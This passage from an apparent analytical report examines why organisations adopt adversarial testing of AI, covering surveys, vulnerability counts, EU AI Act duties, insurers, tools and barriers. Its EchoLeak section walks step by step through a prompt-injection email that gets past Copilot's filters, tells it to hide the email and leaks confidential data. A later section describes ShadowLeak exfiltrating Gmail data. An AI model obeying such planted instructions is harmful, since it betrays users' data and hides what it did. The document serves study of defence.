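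Every result should appear both as a share of all organisations and as a share of those that use AI. If 20% of companies use AI in one year and a quarter of those test it, 5% of all companies test. If 40% use AI the next year and a quarter of those test it, the share of all companies that test doubles to 10%, even though a company that uses AI is no more likely to test it than before.

About half of the sample could be companies that also took part the previous year. Researchers could then count how many had started testing and how many had stopped, which they cannot do from BSIMM's published totals. The other half would be newly selected, so that the survey also covered new companies and did not depend entirely on those willing to answer every year.

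Finally, the researchers should check a random sample of the answers. A company that said yes would show an interviewer its latest test report, with the date, the system attacked and the outcome the testers tried to cause. If 30% of companies said yes but only two-thirds of the checked reports described a real attack on an AI system, the better estimate would be 20%. The interviewers should also speak to a second person at some companies that said no, because a security chief may not know that a data science team has been attacking its own fraud detector. They would need to repeat these checks every year, since a change in how loosely people use the term "AI red teaming" could otherwise look like a change in how many companies do it.

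## Why organisations are adopting it

Vendors, consultants and journalists offer many reasons for the growth in adversarial testing of AI, but some came too late to explain the growth attributed to them. The doubling that Black Duck reported in January 2025 came from assessments it had already finished, so later events cannot have caused it. The World Economic Forum's rise from 37% to 64% covers the year to autumn 2025, so a few later events could have contributed to it. Laws are an exception, because companies may prepare for a law before it applies.

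| Event | Date | Could it have affected BSIMM15? | Could it have affected the Forum's later survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers present the free testing tools PyRIT and garak | 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| The EU's AI Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | Through early preparation | Through early preparation |
| Researchers publish EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot | 11 June 2025 | No | Yes |
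| Developers of the largest models must run adversarial tests in the EU | 2 August 2025 | Through early preparation | Yes, but only just |
| Standard US liability wording gains exclusions for generative AI | January 2026 | No | No |
| The EU's main duties for high-risk AI begin | 2 December 2027 | Through early preparation | Through early preparation |

An event that passes this test is a possible cause, but it still needs evidence that it influenced anyone.

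### More models, connected to more systems

The simplest explanation is that organisations have more AI to test. Connecting a language model to a company's email, documents or payments gives attackers a new target. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that by mid-2024 more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using the emails and files they can access.

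However, companies can deploy AI for years without testing it. Hinton (2026), in *Security Leaders Say AI Innovation Comes First. Insurers Are Asking Questions*, describes a poll by Tevora, a security consultancy, in which two in five security leaders said their company put AI innovation ahead of security and only 16% said security came first. Tevora also reports that security chiefs often become involved only after the business has approved, bought and installed an AI tool. Tevora sells advice on these problems, but its finding at least shows why more deployment does not necessarily lead to more testing.

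Microsoft has given a rare first-hand explanation. Its red team automated its tests because it had too many AI products to test by hand. This supports the idea that wider deployment leads organisations to test on a larger scale, but Microsoft develops AI, so its reasons may not apply to a bank that rents a model. The BSIMM scorecard doesn't show other firms' reasons because it records only what they do.

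### EchoLeak

A published attack may also persuade a company to test, particularly if the target resembles a system it uses. EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security found in Copilot, is one of the best-documented examples. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve that email, Copilot could leak confidential material without the employee clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral describe four steps:

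1. The email got past Microsoft's prompt injection filter because its instructions read like an ordinary request to a colleague. It also contained a line telling Copilot not to mention the email in its answer.
2. Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential material into a web address in its answer. Another filter removed outside links, but it missed a format in which the address appears separately from the linked words.
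3. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers made Copilot present the address as an image. The application tried to load the image automatically.
4. Copilot's security settings blocked images from unapproved sites. The approved sites included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other web addresses, so the researchers sent the request through it. The Teams service then contacted the attacker's server and delivered the confidential material as part of the address.

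Testing only the language model would have missed the last two steps, because they depended on how the application displayed the answer. A conventional test of the web page might have found the Teams weakness but not the email that exploited it.

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

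Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone using prompt injection to extract data from an AI product in commercial use. The researchers staged the theft themselves, so the case shows that the attack worked but was not a criminal breach. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the method as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) records an earlier Copilot flaw, discovered in February 2024 and fixed in July, that let a phishing email make Copilot search the victim's inbox and hide the results in a link, which the victim had to click for the attack to work.

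The 2024 flaw could have influenced firms in BSIMM15, but EchoLeak became public five months too late to do so. Reddy and Gujral recommend continuous adversarial testing as one response to EchoLeak. It is plausible that published attacks have led companies to begin testing, but neither Reddy and Gujral nor the other accounts name a company that did so because of these attacks.

### What a count of AI vulnerabilities includes

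Vendors also point to the growing number of known flaws. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, counted 2,130 AI-related vulnerability records published in 2025, up 34.6% from 1,583 in 2024. The records come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, which gives each publicly reported flaw in a product its own number, such as CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak.

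Girnus and colleagues used keywords to find possible AI records and a language model to check them. Their definition of AI is broad, as the totals for 2018 to 2025 show. The shares add up to more than 100% because a record can belong to more than one category. The table omits some categories.

| Category | Records | Share of all 6,086 | Typical flaw |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Graphics processors and AI hardware | 3,127 | 51.4% | A memory error in a driver gives an attacker extra privileges |
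| Machine-learning frameworks | 1,624 | 26.7% | A malicious model file runs a hidden program |
| Language-model tools and applications | 1,243 | 20.4% | An attacker makes an application run code |
| Agents | 363 | 6.0% | A flaw in the limits on what an agent can do |
| Servers that connect models to tools through MCP | 102 | 1.7% | An attacker makes the server run a command |

Many of these are conventional software flaws. A company would usually fix a faulty graphics driver by installing an update, and would not need to attack a model to find it. Among the 664 AI records with a recorded weakness type, the most common was cross-site scripting, an old web flaw in which an attacker's code runs in another person's browser. The count also leaves out most weaknesses in private systems. If a bank found that its fraud detector accepted certain fraudulent payments, it would not normally publish a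 CVE record.

Vulnerability records of all types rose by 17.9% in 2025. If AI-related records had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 1,867, so general growth in reporting could account for roughly half of their increase. The remaining increase is still substantial. Records for agents rose from 74 to 263, and those for language-model tools and applications from 419 to 756.

Vulnerability records can also increase because more people are looking for flaws. AI-related records rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, which Girnus and colleagues attribute to Google's security audits of TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework. They interpret the recent growth as evidence that attackers are targeting AI as it comes into everyday use, but a vulnerability record only shows that someone found and reported a flaw.

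The increase in 2025 came too late to affect BSIMM15. The increase in 2024 was larger, from 692 records to 1,583, and could have made security teams more concerned about AI. But more testing may also have caused part of the increase, because it leads to more discoveries and therefore more records.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing, but only from developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning highly capable models that could cause large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security. Since 2 August 2025, *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) has required these developers to conduct and document adversarial tests to identify and reduce systemic risks. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since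 August 2026.

A bank that rents such a model does not take on this duty merely by using it, but the developer's tests will not cover the bank's own refund rules.

Article 15 of the Act applies to more ordinary companies because it covers "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or sort job applications. A bank's loan-scoring model would probably fall under it, but the bank's assistant probably would not, because the areas Legal 500 lists do not include refunds or general customer service.

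The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Article 15 does not mention adversarial testing, but it gives developers a strong practical reason to do it. A bank, for example, would find it hard to show that its loan model resists evasion without trying to evade it.

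It is less clear how much testing would be enough. Article 15 asks for an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in both articles.

The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. Those for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, begin on 2 August 2028. According to the regulation, technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Legal 500's account of 20 November treats both dates as fixed, even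 if the standards are not ready. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the postponement does not affect the duties on general-purpose models.

The high-risk duties will generally apply to systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore put a loan model into service in November 2027 and avoid Article 15 as long as it didn't significantly change the design.

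The Act is a weak explanation for the doubling. When Black Duck published BSIMM15, the Act had been in force for five months and some firms may already have been preparing, but the high-risk duties were more than a year and a half away and the standards that would explain how to comply were late. The Act better explains testing by the largest developers after August 2025, though Microsoft and others were testing their models well before then. Guidance from NIST and OWASP may also encourage testing by explaining how to do it, but it is voluntary.

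### Insurers and customers

Insurers could encourage testing by refusing cover to companies that do not test their AI, or by charging them more. Tevora's Jeremiah Sahlberg told Hinton that insurers now ask companies about their rules for using AI, lists of AI systems and procedures for evaluating risk. This is a consultant's account of what insurers do, and a company could answer all three questions without attacking a model.

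Established insurance requirements also mostly concern conventional security. National Law Review's *The Tightening Gate* describes insurers demanding proof of controls such as multi-factor login, offline backups and scans for weaknesses visible from the internet. Insurers may refuse cover or deny a claim if a company lacks these controls. They could also make AI testing a condition of cover, which would be a much stronger incentive than a question on a form.

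In a study by the research organisation RAND, published in September 2026, Romanosky and Robinson read insurers' regulatory filings and found that most of the market had not declared a position on how to treat losses caused by AI (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*).

The insurance industry is moving in opposite directions on AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that the organisation that writes much of the standard wording for US insurance policies introduced its first general liability exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Leading cyber insurers now state explicitly that they cover security failures caused by AI, though sometimes with low limits. For example, a policy that covers up to $5 million might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

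An insurance exclusion could encourage testing, because the company would have to bear the loss itself. Cover could also encourage testing if the insurer required it, but could discourage it otherwise. The January 2026 exclusions came too late to explain the growth reported in BSIMM15 or the Forum's survey.

Customers can apply similar pressure by asking for test results before they buy, since a supplier's weakness can become their own. *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* (Hinton, 2026) gives the example of LiteLLM, an open-source AI tool. Attackers released a corrupted version that was available for 40 minutes in March. Mercor, which supplies data for AI, installed it and later reported a breach, although Mercor's customers had not chosen the tool.

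The same article describes a scan of 18,160 AI suppliers by Black Kite, a company whose data some insurers use when deciding whether to offer cover. The scan flagged a critical unpatched flaw at one in three suppliers. Black Kite's research chief called each flag a "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole", because the company had examined the suppliers only from outside. He also said the AI supply chain was failing in ordinary ways. A supplier could clear such a flag by updating its software, so pressure based on these scans encourages patching far more directly than it encourages adversarial testing of models.

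Customers may still demand adversarial tests in private contracts. The SANS survey found that more organisations were running AI-specific assessments of their suppliers, but Bromiley suspected that some of these were only forms to fill in. Customer pressure is therefore a reasonable explanation, but there is little direct evidence for it.

### Cheaper tools

Free tools could increase testing by lowering its cost. PyRIT and garak both appeared early enough to affect BSIMM15.

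Software is only part of the cost, however. Suppose each run of the bank's assistant costs 5 cents. An automated search with 4,000 runs would cost 200 euros. A specialist who charges 800 euros a day would cost 8,000 euros for ten days of writing abuse cases, building an isolated copy and checking the results. Free tools would save some of that time, but someone would still have to write the abuse cases for the bank's own refund rules.

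BSIMM offers little support for this explanation either, because the number of participants using automation to mimic attackers did not grow between BSIMM14 and BSIMM15. Firms outside the study may have behaved differently.

### Promotion by firms that sell testing

Companies that sell security products have a direct interest in persuading others to test, which they can do by publishing attacks, measuring security gaps and advertising their services. Aim Security, which found EchoLeak, is an AI security firm, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft confirmed the flaw and fixed it, so the firm's commercial interest does not weaken the finding.

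In an article about BSIMM16, Black Duck says AI has caused the most significant shift in application security since companies moved to software built for the cloud. It also says leading firms are already developing attack patterns for particular technologies, but the unofficial figures show fewer participants doing so than in BSIMM15. Some firms may well have started this work because of AI, but the totals cannot establish that AI is the main cause, or even that the activity is growing.

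Vendor promotion is still a plausible cause of adoption. A security chief who reads that most competitors test their AI may ask for a budget to do the same, even if the statistic is unreliable. Vendors were promoting their services before and after BSIMM15, so timing cannot rule this out. To measure the effect, researchers would have to ask buyers what prompted their first test, and preferably check the answers against documents from the time.

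### General growth in security work

Firms may also have begun more adversarial testing because they were doing more security work in general. Boote reports that BSIMM15 showed a 30% increase in groups that research new threats, and growth in tools that identify software components. He links the work on components to regulation and to companies that sell software to the US government. These companies had a reason to expand their security programmes even if they used no AI.

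A larger programme could include more abuse-case testing simply because it had more staff and money. A company might hire someone to research attacks on its payment system and build tests from the findings. BSIMM could credit the company for this even if no AI model was involved.

Security work did not grow in every area, though. Boote also notes that the share of participants offering basic software security training fell from 100% in the first BSIMM study to 51.2% in BSIMM15. General growth is therefore an incomplete explanation. Firms seem to have expanded some activities and cut others, and the published totals do not show how often AI influenced those choices.

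The timing of the doubling best fits wider deployment and general growth in security work. Published attacks from 2024 and free tools may also have helped. The evidence that any of these caused the new adversarial tests is indirect, and the statement that AI contributed comes from Black Duck itself.

### Why many organisations still do not test

Cost is one barrier, and it continues after the first test. The bank would have to fix the flaws that testers found and test again whenever it changed the model, prompt or tools. Most of the AI findings in Cobalt's data remained unresolved. A manager who already has a long list of unrepaired flaws may see little benefit in paying someone to find more.

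Testers also need an unusual combination of skills. To test the bank's assistant properly, a team has to understand language models, ordinary web security and the bank's refund rules. A small company may not have anyone who understands all three, and may reasonably decide to test its payment controls instead.

When it is unclear who owns an AI system, no one may propose testing it. If a customer service department buys an assistant on its own, the security team may not know it exists, while the department may assume the supplier has tested it. Tevora's finding that security chiefs often become involved late fits this pattern. Some insurers now request a list of AI systems, which could help because a team cannot plan tests for systems it does not know about.

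Even a customer with the will and skill to test a supplier's product may have limited access to it. Microsoft's customers could not inspect or repair the Copilot filters that the EchoLeak attack defeated. They had to rely on Microsoft to fix the flaw, which it did on its own servers. Customers could send test emails to Copilot from outside, but if an attack failed, they would not have known which safeguard had stopped it.

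A customer may also be unable to see a successful attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack that researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed in early August. A hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature search a user's Gmail account and send private data to an attacker's address. OpenAI's servers sent the data, so the transfer might not have appeared in the records of the user's browser or the company's own computers. A company that tested the feature and checked only those records could have concluded that the attack failed.

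A large customer can ask for better access, such as permission to run tests, copies of the supplier's test results and logs of what the assistant does. It has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, but according to Tevora, the security chief is often absent at that stage.
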